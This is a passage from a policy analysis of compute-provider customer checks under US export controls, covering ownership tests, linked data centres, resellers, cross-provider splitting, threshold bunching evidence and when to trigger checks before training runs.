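The tests give different results when ownership is mixed. Suppose one investor owns a holding company with stakes in five companies: 100% of the first, 60% of the second, 50% of the third, 30% of the fourth and 10% of the fifth. The holding company also chooses the fifth company's board. The first company divides its chips equally between two accounts.

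| Test | Companies added together | Largest total | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | none | 200 H100s | no |
| Legal entity | none | 200 H100s | no |
| Beneficial owner, 25% or more | first to fourth | 800 H100s | yes |
| Ownership of 50% or more | first to third | 600 H100s | no |
| Ultimate parent, judged by control | first, second, fifth and perhaps third | 600 to 800 H100s | perhaps |

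Banks use the 25% test. They also ask who controls a company, so the fifth company would join the group if it named the investor. But it could probably name its own chief executive instead, and the provider would then miss the connection.

The 50% test comes from US Treasury blocking sanctions, which apply to any company in which sanctioned people together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar test for companies on the Entity List and some other lists in its affiliates rule of September 2025, but suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of December 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so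 the rule's return may depend on diplomacy.

The ultimate-parent test is in force for exports of advanced chips, and Mondaq (2026) advises exporters to identify a buyer's parent before shipping. The test is difficult to apply to the third company in the table, which may have no single parent if another investor holds the other half.

The tests also differ in how they treat chains of ownership. Suppose an investor owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a customer. Multiplying the shares gives the investor 25% of the customer, just enough to meet the bank test. The Treasury instead looks at each link in the chain separately. If it has sanctioned the investor, it treats the holding company as blocked because the investor owns half of it, and then treats the customer as blocked because the holding company owns half of the customer.

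Sanctions officials use ownership to decide whether a restriction on one person also covers a company. A compute provider instead needs to decide whether several customers are really one, and a low ownership threshold can lead it to group customers that act independently. If one investor owns 25% of each of ten start-ups, and each start-up rents 100 H100s, a provider with such a threshold would treat them as one customer with 1,000 H100s, even if they had no other connection.

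A provider could automatically add up the use of companies that share a majority owner or a controlling parent, and ask questions when companies share a 25% owner. It could also look for signs that companies work together, such as a shared payment card, administrator or storage account. There is a precedent in British tax law, which lets the tax authority treat separate businesses as one for VAT if they have close financial, economic and organisational links. A similar power might catch the fifth company in the example, whose shareholdings reveal very little.

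### Linked data centres

The remote access rule also requires adding up chips across sites, because its limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator that rents Chinese companies 500 H100s at each of two sites provides 7.9 million TPP per site and 15.8 million in total. Whether its chip supplier needs a licence could depend on how the operator has connected the sites.

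Some sites are clearly linked. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. It is harder to say whether an ordinary cloud company's regions are linked. The company may copy customers' data between regions and move work away from a busy site, but few customers train one model across several regions. If BIS counts such regions as linked, a single limit of about 760 H100s could cover the company's Chinese customers across much of the world.

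Counting linked sites together makes sense if BIS mainly wants to limit training, which needs closely connected chips. It makes less sense as a limit on running finished models, since a company can serve its users just as well from four unconnected sites.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute they provide to Chinese and other covered customers separate. An operator could put all of these customers in one isolated data centre and keep their total below the limit. It could also spread them across several isolated sites. If BIS agreed that the sites were separate, four sites with 750 H100s each would provide 3,000 H100s, or about 47 million TPP, without a licence.

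Separation would cut customers off from spare machines and backups elsewhere, and the operator might need separate networks, storage and scheduling software. The operator would also need records showing which customers used which machines. A software barrier between sites that still share a network may not count as separation, because the definition includes digital links.

Morrison Foerster's description doesn't mention who owns the sites. If two companies connect their data centres, BIS might count the sites together, and each company would then need to know how much the other rents to covered customers. They would have to settle this in a contract before connecting the sites.

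### Resellers, brokers and shared research accounts

A reseller rents compute from an operator and rents it out again. BIS's remote access rule refers to "direct or indirect access", so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting a reseller between itself and a Chinese company. If a Singapore reseller rents 2,000 H100s from an operator and rents 800 of them to a company in Shanghai, the operator has indirectly provided the Shanghai company with 12.7 million TPP.

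The provider could count everything a reseller rents as the reseller's own use. This is simple, and the reseller doesn't have to hand over a customer list, but a reseller with 500 small customers would look like one very large user. The provider could instead ask for the name and total use of each of the reseller's customers. Resellers may resist, because the provider could use the list to approach those customers directly.

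As a compromise, the provider could ask a reseller only about customers who use more than a tenth of the boundary. The reseller would also have to give each customer's company registration number, so that the provider could recognise a company renting 300 H100s through each of three resellers. If the reseller refused, the provider would add up all of the reseller's use and apply the closer checks to the reseller itself.

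Governments can also put the duty on whoever deals with the final user. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, one condition for exporting chips to China is that the company receiving them must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. That company is best placed to know its users, but it also earns money from them.

When a broker only introduces a customer to a provider, the customer signs a contract with the provider, which can count the customer's use in the normal way. If the broker signs the contract itself, the provider should treat the broker as a reseller. A broker that places one customer's work with several providers may be the only company that knows the customer's total use, so it would be useful to require the broker to report that total.

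Shared research accounts raise a similar problem, though with less reason for suspicion. A university computing centre might rent 1,000 H100s for 200 research groups, an average of five each. If the provider counts the university as one legal entity, its use comes to 2.2 million accelerator-hours in 90 days and crosses the boundary. If the provider counts each researcher separately, the university would have to send it the names of hundreds of students.

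Many academic computing centres already award compute to named projects and record how much each one uses. The provider could check the university once and let it monitor its own projects, if the university agrees to report any single project whose use crosses the boundary. This would work badly if researchers shared passwords or lent their allocation to an outside company, so the university would need to check who was logging in.

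### One customer at two providers

Even a provider that correctly identifies every affiliate sees only part of a customer's use if the customer also rents elsewhere. The developer with the 1.8-million-hour run could train for 30 days with one provider, save the partly trained model, copy it to a second provider and continue there. Each provider would record 900,000 hours. The two clusters never have to work together, so the developer loses little more than the time needed to move its files and set up again.

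A capacity boundary would catch this developer, because 1,250 H100s amount to 19.8 million TPP and either provider can see that many chips. It wouldn't catch a customer who rented 400 H100s from each provider at the same time. At each provider, the customer would have 6.3 million TPP and use 864,000 hours in 90 days, which is below both boundaries, even though its combined use would be above both.

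The simplest remedy would be for each provider to require customers to declare what they and their affiliates rent elsewhere, including orders they haven't yet received. The AI Diffusion Framework relied on similar declarations from chip buyers, but BIS never enforced it, so there is no record of how honest the buyers would have been. Large companies with reputations to protect would probably tell the truth. A false declaration could also help prosecutors, who might be able to disprove it with two invoices.

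A government register would depend less on honesty. Providers could report every customer above a low level, such as 100,000 hours in 90 days, and an agency would add the figures together. A customer who wanted to use a million hours without appearing in the register would have to split them among at least eleven providers. Use at the reporting level comes to about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so the register would contain somewhat more customers than the 140 to 5,600 estimated earlier for 10^24.

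Providers would need a common way to identify companies, such as the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier used in financial markets. The agency would also need ownership data to tell which companies are affiliated. The United States passed a law in 2021 to create a register of company owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. A compute register would also gather many developers' trade secrets in one place.

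Privacy-preserving matching is meant to find the total without creating such a register. Each provider first turns its customers' identifiers into codes, using a protocol with secret keys that reveals only the customers the providers have in common. The keys are needed because, with an ordinary scrambling function, someone with a public list of companies could scramble every entry and look for matches.

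They can then add up a shared customer's hours without showing each other their figures. Suppose providers A and B each have a total of 864,000 hours for the customer. Provider A picks a large random number, r, sends it to one independent server and sends 864,000 − r to another. Provider B does the same with a random number of its own, s. The servers compute:

first server: r + s

second server: (864,000 − r) + (864,000 − s)

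Neither server's result reveals anything useful alone, but the two add up to 1,728,000. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number so that the size of a share reveals nothing. With a further step, the servers could reveal only whether the total exceeded one million. Employers in Boston have used similar methods to pool salary data for a study of pay gaps, so the cryptography works in real use. However, no group of cloud companies is known to have used it for customer checks.

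Matching protects honest customers well, but it finds only customers who use the same identity at both providers. If a developer rents from one provider through a Singapore company and from another through a Dubai company, and neither company declares its owner, the codes won't match. A register would also miss the link at first, but an investigator who later discovered the common owner could use the register to add up the two companies' use. That would be impossible with a matching system that kept no records. Declarations backed by a register therefore seem better for finding hidden customers. Matching is more attractive where providers won't trust a government with their records, or where the law forbids sharing them.

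None of these methods covers a foreign provider that doesn't take part. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. This could persuade some governments to cooperate, but a customer's use in countries that don't would still be missing from the total.

### Megaspeed and rentals through third countries

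Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of passing on Nvidia chips, gives some idea of how these tests might work on a real group. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

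Neither department has announced a finding about who owned Megaspeed or who used its chips. No charges against the company had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce has since added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which is an administrative decision and not a conviction. Revell reported the listing on 23 November in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

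Singapore has been running its own investigation since February 2025. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that it concerns possible false declarations connected with server purchases, and that the government says it is unrelated to espionage.

Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate, acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. Mills also reports that inspectors found sealed equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, which could mean that someone intended to ship it elsewhere. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes suspicions that the company is a front for the Chinese government. Megaspeed says the claims in media reports lack "verifiable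 evidence" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

If Mills's dates are right, Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix kept receiving equipment for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. This could happen if a seller blocked one company by name without checking its affiliates. Speedmatrix could also have bought from other sellers or received orders it had placed earlier.

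A volume boundary would have easily flagged the group. At the price implied by Anthropic's estimate ($40 million for 1,700 chips), $4.8 billion would buy about 200,000 H100s, though some of the money presumably went on other equipment. Speedmatrix alone would have crossed every boundary discussed so far. But a large order is normal for a cloud company, and you can't tell from its size who will use the chips.

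Which test would have revealed the user depends on which allegation, if any, is true. If a company in China secretly controlled Megaspeed, the ultimate-parent test was the relevant one, but it would have worked only if someone had discovered the real owner. Exporters have needed a licence in such cases since 2023. If Megaspeed was independent and rented its chips to Chinese companies, its supplier would have needed the names of Megaspeed's customers. The supplier had much less reason to ask for them until November 2026, because BIS did not treat such rentals as exports before then. If someone shipped the chips on to China, the chips would not have appeared in a cloud company's usage records, and an inspector counting machines would have been more likely to notice they were missing.

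There is less evidence about other Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny mentions a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI companies are trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad. This does not establish that any of them hid their identity or broke a rule. Any provider that checks legal entities can identify a company that rents in its own name. If the company rents through a Singapore subsidiary, the provider has to identify the ultimate parent. If it rents through a reseller, the provider needs the reseller's customer list.

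A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s openly from each of five operators whose data centres aren't linked. Each operator would correctly record a Chinese customer with 11.1 million TPP, and only a register or a matching system would show that the company had 3,500 H100s in total. If those operators had no other covered customers, the arrangement would apparently be legal without a licence.

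## Whether customers would stay just below a boundary

The company with 700 H100s at each of five operators chose its orders to stay below the boundary. Customers with nothing to hide might also reduce their use, just to avoid paperwork. If enough of them did, a provider would see many customers slightly below the boundary and very few slightly above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Nobody appears to have measured bunching for compute, so the evidence comes from tax, labour law and banking.

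### When holding back pays

*Bunching*, a research review by Kleven (2016), distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a notch, the whole burden applies as soon as the threshold is crossed. At a kink, the total burden doesn't jump, but each additional unit adds more to it than units below the threshold did. A check that costs a customer $50,000 when it reaches its 500,001st accelerator-hour would be a notch, while a charge of ten cents for every hour above 500,000 would be a kink. Most proposals for customer checks are notches, because a provider asks for all the documents at once.

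Suppose a customer wants q accelerator-hours, the boundary is T, and the checks cost the customer C in staff time, legal fees and delay. Let v be the net value of an hour, meaning what it is worth to the customer minus the rental price. By stopping at T, the customer loses v for each of the q − T hours it gives up, but saves C. It therefore holds back if:

C > v(q − T)

If checks cost a customer $50,000 and each hour of compute has a net value of $0.50, a customer who wants up to 100,000 hours above the boundary is better off stopping at it. The table compares this range with three possible boundaries. The two higher boundaries are the H100-hours needed for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

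| Cost of crossing | Range of hours above the boundary | Share of a 500,000-hour boundary | Share of 7 million hours | Share of 70 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| $500,000 | 1 million | 200% | 14% | 1.4% |
| $5 million | 10 million | 2,000% | 143% | 14% |

A $50,000 check would keep a much smaller share of customers below a high boundary than below a low one. Suppose that lowering the boundary tenfold means that ten times as many customers cross it, as in the upper estimates given earlier for 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. About a sixth of the customers who would otherwise cross a 500,000-hour boundary would then stay below it, compared with about one in seventy at 7 million hours.

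The bottom row is more worrying because the customers the checks are meant to find have the strongest reason to stay below the boundary. C is mostly paperwork for an honest company, but for a front company it includes the risk of losing the whole project, which could easily be worth $5 million.

The formula also gives every hour the same value, which probably understates how many customers would stay below the boundary. A company normally keeps renting until another hour is barely worth its price, so it loses the least by giving up the last hours. If the net value of an hour falls steadily from $0.50 at the boundary to zero at q, it averages $0.25, and the range doubles to 200,000 hours.

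### Spanish firms and closer monitoring

The closest parallel is Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit, a tax office set up in 1995 that monitored firms with annual revenue above €6 million more closely. Firms above and below that threshold faced the same tax schedule and filed the same information, but the unit had more auditors per firm, and they were more experienced.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 firms that reported revenue of €3 million to €9 million between 1995 and 2007. They estimated how many firms would have been near the line without the unit by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms further away, then compared that estimate with the actual numbers. Firms close enough to be tempted reported €94,000 (about 1.6%) less revenue on average, counting those that didn't react. Those that did react cut their reported revenue by somewhere between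 €276,000 and €520,000.

Over the same period, small Spanish firms could pay a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower if their revenue stayed below a separate limit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching just below that limit. Apparently some firms minded closer attention from the tax authority more than a higher tax rate, presumably because they were also hiding income.

The accounts support this. If the bunching firms had really sold less, they should have been unusually productive firms that spent little on materials and wages for their size. Spending on each, as a share of revenue, would then be abruptly higher for firms just above the line. The wage share was higher, but the materials share was sharply lower. This suggests that at least some firms below the line were falsifying their accounts, for example by exaggerating their purchases.

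Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among restaurants and shops. Auditors can trace a wholesaler's sales through its customers' books, so a wholesaler has more to fear from extra auditors than a restaurant or shop does. Compute use is very easy to trace, so by the same logic a customer with something to hide has more reason to avoid scrutiny.

### French employers and the number 49

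French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and profit-sharing. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that these duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In the tax data, 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly 49 for a second year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. In their model, fitted to manufacturers, firms that would otherwise have had up to about 59 employees stopped at 49. The estimated burden starts at about a fifth of one worker's annual wage and grows with each extra worker, so it combines a small notch with a kink.

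Many of the firms reporting 49 employees may have had more. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted the workers from payroll records, which an employer can't easily falsify, the spike at 49 disappeared (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*). The share of firms declaring fewer workers than the records showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold.

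Under-reporting worked because hardly anyone checked the declared headcount. The legal headcount was difficult to calculate, so unions and employees often relied on the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but barely changed when the payroll count passed 49. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as those that didn't, so there was little sign that they were turning away workers.

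The two teams disagree about how much this matters. Garicano and colleagues found a weaker but still visible drop in the number of firms at 50 workers in payroll data. Their cost estimates from that data were similar, because they rest mainly on a general shortage of firms above 50 workers rather than on the spike just below. Askenazy and colleagues object that such estimates assume companies obey the rules once they have 50 workers. For compute, the more useful lesson is that a boundary should depend on a number the customer doesn't supply.

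### Banks that stayed small

Banks provide better evidence that firms actually limit their growth to stay below a boundary. A 1995 reform of the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law on lending in poorer areas, gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a lighter examination. *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) found that banks slowed their growth to stay below that line, and that those near it rejected more loan applications from people with low and moderate incomes.

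The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added stricter rules for banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) found more banks than expected just below each threshold after the Act. They found no such excess before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain it. They estimated from the size of the excess that the rules starting at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profits, and those starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. The total for a $50 billion bank is about $4.2 million a year.

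They work backwards from the bank that is only just willing to cross. If g is the natural logarithm of that bank's preferred size divided by the threshold, the cost as a share of profits is:

cost = 1 − (1 + g) × e^(−g)

For a cost of 0.11% of profits, g is about 0.048. A bank that would otherwise have $52.4 billion in assets therefore stops at $50 billion, giving up almost 5% of its size to avoid that cost. It loses little profit by stopping there because its last few loans earn very little. If customers' last few accelerator-hours are worth little to them, they would behave the same way, and even a check that burdens them only slightly could produce noticeable bunching below the boundary.

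Surveys that asked banks to estimate their own costs usually gave much higher figures. Once a compute rule was in force, a government could use bunching in the same way to test customers' complaints about the cost of checks.

### Splitting and the law on cash deposits

A company can also stay below a threshold by splitting up. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention Spanish firms that moved part of their revenue to a new legal entity, and cite a study of Japanese firms that posed as several smaller ones to avoid registering for VAT. Either kind of split would be hard to spot in a chart of firm sizes, because the resulting entities may be well below the threshold.

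Companies can also move their business to partners that are already below a boundary. US law caps the debit card fees that banks with over $10 billion in assets can collect. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of the cap, points out that financial technology companies can keep the higher fees by working with several banks, as long as no partner exceeds $10 billion. This is lawful, and a developer might likewise be able to stay below a compute boundary by spreading its work over several cloud companies.

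The United States made it a crime to split up cash deposits to keep a bank from having to report them, which is called structuring. For example, a shopkeeper with $18,000 in takings may not deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid the report required for a deposit above $10,000, even if the shopkeeper earned the money honestly. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only when the purpose is to avoid the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 each day because that was the day's takings has done nothing wrong.

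The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's copy of the section. It rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The ban took effect in January 1987. Congress changed the law in 1994 so that prosecutors only have to prove that the person meant to evade the report, not that the person also acted "willfully", according to the Department of Justice.

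### What a pile-up can and can't show

A cluster of customers just below a compute boundary would be good evidence that they were reacting to it, especially if the cluster appeared only after the rule began. It is harder to tell how strongly they were reacting. Blomquist and Newey (2017), in *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that the size of a cluster at a kink, such as a point where the tax rate changes, can't be used to measure the strength of the response without assumptions about how people's preferences vary. Thirty customers at the boundary could each have cut their use by 1% if many customers would otherwise have been just above it, or by 10% if few would have been.

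A notch is somewhat more informative because it should also leave a gap above the line. In the $50,000 example, nobody who understood the rule would choose to use 510,000 hours. Real gaps are never empty, though, and many Spanish firms reported revenue just above €6 million, perhaps because hiding sales was too much trouble or the unit didn't worry them.

Finding no cluster of customers just below the boundary would prove less than finding one, because customers who split their use across accounts may be far below the boundary in each one, and those who leave for another country wouldn't appear in the data. At a boundary of 10^26 FLOP, there may also be too few customers to see any pattern.

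### What carries over to compute

False reporting, which explains much of the French spike, should be a minor problem for accelerator-hours, because the provider meters them and needs an accurate count to bill the customer. Customers could still lie about anything the provider doesn't measure, such as who owns them, what they rent elsewhere or whether they are training a model. A provider might also be tempted to help a valuable customer stay below the boundary.

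Splitting use between two accounts looks like a bigger danger than holding back to stay below the boundary. If a second company and account cost $5,000 to set up and run, and v is $0.50, splitting costs less than holding back for any customer who wants more than 10,000 hours above the boundary. It also costs every customer less than a $50,000 check would. Honest companies may still choose not to split, since they would be taking a legal risk to avoid some paperwork. Ownership rules would catch the simplest kind of splitting, but not splitting that used false owners.

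Whether customers can really reduce their compute use depends on what the compute is for. A company serving a popular product can't easily make its users wait until next quarter. A large training run is hard to shrink by much, but trimming it slightly may be easier. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer who cuts a run by 10% loses about three weeks of progress, and one who halves it loses about four and a half months. A developer planning a run just over the boundary might therefore accept a slightly weaker model. One planning a run twice that size would be much more likely to accept the checks or split the work.

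Honest customers would probably stay just below a boundary most often when it is low, because the cost of a check is then large compared with the bill. Fewer would do so near the frontier, so customers who stayed just below a boundary there would deserve more suspicion.

### Several small steps

A government could spread the checks over several boundaries. For example, a customer might face $10,000 of checks at each of 500,000, 600,000, 700,000, 800,000 and 900,000 hours, instead of $50,000 at 500,000. Customers would then hold back at five boundaries instead of one, but with v at $0.50, the most that any customer would give up to stay below a boundary would fall from 100,000 hours to 20,000.

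US bank regulators tried something similar in 2019, when they replaced the $50 billion threshold with smaller increases in regulation at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) finds that bunching below $50 billion then declined, and banks grew past that level about twice as often. It also finds new bunching below $100 billion, where banks first face stress tests and extra liquidity rules, and less below $250 billion, where most of the changes tighten existing rules.

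This supports smaller steps, though the reform also removed the burden at $50 billion, which would have reduced bunching there anyway. The samples are also small, with only five banks growing past $100 billion after the reform and four before.

More steps mean more rules for customers to follow and more levels for the provider to monitor. If the provider asks about ownership only at the last step, a front company can avoid the question by keeping its compute use just below that step. The provider would do better to ask about ownership first and leave expensive but less revealing work, such as a detailed review of the project, until later.

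### Duties that grow gradually

If the burden were a kink, a customer would hold back only if the extra cost per hour exceeded v. At an extra cost of ten cents an hour, a customer with a net value of $0.50 an hour would keep adding hours. A provider could approximate a kink by reviewing a customer's activity once for every 50,000 hours above the boundary, so that the work grows with use. But it has to verify an owner's identity all at once, so some part of the check will always be a notch.

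Customers can have less reason to stay below a boundary if most of the cost of crossing it comes only once. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a yearly cost afterwards. The cost of a compute check could be mostly one-off. A customer who expects to cross next year anyway would then gain only a year's delay by holding back. At 10% interest, delaying a $50,000 bill for a year saves about $5,000, which is worth giving up roughly 10,000 hours, not 100,000. But a one-off check goes out of date when the customer's ownership changes.

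In 2019 France introduced another kind of delay, making some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm had exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. This helps employers who have a temporary rush of work. A delay like this would be useless for compute, because a customer could finish a three-month training run and delete the account long before any check was due.

### Random checks and hidden triggers

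A provider could also check some customers below the boundary at random. If it checked 5% of those using between half the boundary and all of it, the expected saving from staying below would fall only from $50,000 to $47,500, so honest customers would limit their use almost as often. The Spanish evidence supports this, since firms bunched just below €6 million even though they could still be audited there.

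Random checks are more effective against customers who split their usage across accounts. If someone runs twenty accounts in that range and the provider picks each account independently, there is a 64% chance that it checks at least one. Whether the check reveals the other nineteen depends on how good it is. Random checks also burden smaller customers who have done nothing to attract attention, and the provider would need to show that it was choosing at random.

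Hiding the exact boundary could stop honest customers from bunching below it. Suppose a provider announces that closer checks start somewhere between 400,000 and 600,000 hours, and secretly draws a boundary in that range for each customer. For a customer placing a single order for the year, each hour in the range adds an average of $0.25 to the expected cost of a $50,000 check. An honest customer with v at $0.50 would therefore order what it needs. A front company with $5 million to lose would face an expected cost of $25 an hour and stop at 400,000.

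The provider could keep a published boundary and add a hidden secondary trigger, such as compute use at 95% to 100% of the boundary for several periods in a row. This would catch careful evaders, but also companies whose fixed budgets happen to keep them in that range. Hidden triggers reduce customers' legal certainty, as secret scores do, and evaders can probe for them with accounts they don't mind losing. They seem acceptable for asking a customer a few questions, but not for refusing service.

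### Penalties for splitting

A law modelled on the structuring offence could forbid customers to divide their use to avoid checks. It would make splitting riskier without adding any work for customers who stay in one account. The law would have to allow real reductions in use, since a start-up that makes do with 490,000 hours is no more dishonest than a person who deposits less cash because they earned less.

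Intent to stay below the boundary would be harder to prove for compute than for cash. Few people have a good reason to make two $9,000 deposits instead of one of $18,000, but companies often use several cloud providers to get a better price, find scarce chips or have a backup. Prosecutors would probably need messages discussing the boundary, or a set of companies that exist only to rent chips. If the offence isn't clearly defined, cautious firms might stop using a second provider. A government could reduce that risk by protecting any customer who declares all its accounts, so that only concealed splitting is an offence. The penalty would still do little to deter a customer abroad who never expects to face a US court. The provider's power to close every linked account is probably a stronger threat to that customer.

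## Checking before a training run or after the compute is used

Closing a customer's accounts achieves little if the customer has already trained its model and copied it elsewhere. A provider therefore has to decide when to start its checks as well as how much compute use should trigger them. It could start when a customer requests a larger quota, reserves chips or describes its plans, when the customer's rate of use suggests it will cross that threshold, or when a bill shows it already has.

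### How far a run gets before the checks end

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 4,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 7 million accelerator-hours, which cost about $19 million. The chips supply 96,000 accelerator-hours a day, so the run takes about 73 days. The developer crosses the boundary of one million accelerator-hours on day 11. In the table's scenario, the checks take two weeks and the developer keeps training until they end.

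| Trigger | Checks start | Checks end | Share of run done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation made eight weeks ahead | 56 days before training | 42 days before training | none |
| Plan declared two weeks ahead | 14 days before training | as training starts | none |
| Projection from three days of use | day 3 | day 17 | 23% |
| Meter reaches one million hours | day 11 | day 25 | 34% |
| Monthly bill | day 30 | day 44 | 60% |

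Checks prompted by the monthly bill would come too late even if they were faster. If they took one day, the developer would still have done 42% of the training run by the time they ended.

A provider that reads its meters every day does much better, but it still can't finish two weeks of checks before this developer crosses the boundary. A customer that starts with more than about 3,000 H100s uses a million GPU-hours in under two weeks. For the largest customers, only a reservation or a declared plan gives the provider enough notice.

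The warnings that Heim and Egan suggest at 50% and 80% of the threshold have the same weakness. The developer reaches 50% on day 6 and the threshold five days later, while a customer with 500 chips would take six weeks to get from one to the other. It would make more sense to start the checks when a customer is two weeks from the threshold at its current rate, or immediately if it is already closer.

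Projections also produce false alarms. If a provider assumes that one day's use will continue for 90 days, it will flag anyone who runs 463 H100s for a day, including a company that only wanted them for a weekend. Waiting three days removes some of these cases, and asking the customer when it expects to stop would remove more.

A customer can lie about its plan, and Heim and Egan warn that providers would struggle to verify a stated purpose without intruding on customers' privacy. Lies about the size of a training run are easier to catch. If a customer declares a run of 10^24 FLOP, it should need about 700,000 chip-hours, or just over a week on 4,000 chips. If the chips are still busy on day 9, the provider has good reason to ask why.

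### Why developers reserve large clusters

Developers usually have to reserve a cluster of this size, because they need thousands of chips close together on a fast network and can't count on that many being available. Google rents its general-purpose GPUs on demand, but not the clustered ones it recommends for large training runs, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*. Customers have to arrange reservations longer than 90 days through their Google account team.

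Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* lists the information a customer must provide, including the machine type, the number of machines, and the start and end times. The provider can use these to calculate the maximum number of accelerator-hours before the customer uses any. The list doesn't include the intended use, though an account manager could easily ask. Google approves the final request within minutes, so any serious check would have to happen earlier, while the account team is preparing the draft.

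Providers also want commitments before they build. CoreWeave told shareholders that its contracted backlog grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion in 2025, and that its average contract lengthened from four years to five. A five-year contract for 4,000 H100s covers about 175 million accelerator-hours. The provider knows from the start that the customer will cross a boundary of one million hours, but not when the customer will begin any particular training run.

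Checks made at signing can be out of date by the time training starts. Fortune (2025) reported that a construction delay led CoreWeave and one customer to reschedule delivery and extend their contract. If a customer changes owners during such a delay, the provider would be relying on answers about its previous owners. The provider could address this by asking the customer to briefly confirm its earlier answers just before delivery, without repeating the full check.

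### Where reservations give little warning

Some reservations leave almost no time for a check. In AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers can book machines up to eight weeks ahead, but some blocks start within 30 minutes. An organisation can reserve up to 256 machines for any one date. If each has eight H100s, that is 2,048 chips, which provide about a million chip-hours in 21 days.

A block can last up to six months, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025). AWS's published limits would therefore allow a developer to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 143 days with the maximum number of machines. However, AWS might not have that many machines free, and because each block has at most 64, the developer might not get them all on one fast network.

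Quota requests would be a poor trigger here, because machines in these blocks don't count towards a customer's on-demand quota. Google's self-service reservations don't use quota either. Customers can use them to book up to 80 machines for 90 days, or 1.4 million accelerator-hours at eight chips a machine.

A quota for on-demand machines has no end date, so a customer with a quota for 4,000 chips might use them for an afternoon or a year. AWS reviews every request to raise a quota, but it also raises on-demand quotas automatically as customers use more, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. A customer could therefore pass a threshold without making the request that was supposed to trigger a check.

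On-demand rental is less worrying when the provider limits it to a small number of chips. Nebius lets customers rent up to 32 H100s or H200s without approval or talking to sales staff, according to *Self-service AI clusters*. A customer with 32 chips would need more than three and a half years to use a million chip-hours. Someone could open 125 accounts to get 4,000 chips, but the chips would probably be useless for training one large model unless they were connected by a fast network.

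Other companies sell larger clusters on flexible terms. Together AI, a cloud company, offers hourly, daily and multi-month commitments, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If a customer pays by the hour, the provider doesn't know when the customer will stop, so it has to rely on a projection of total use.

Extending a contract in steps can also hide a large project. The developer in the example could reserve its 4,000 chips for ten days, or 960,000 chip-hours, and then keep extending the reservation without any single order crossing the million-hour boundary. The provider should add each extension to what the customer has already used and reserved, and start the checks at the first extension that takes the total over a million.

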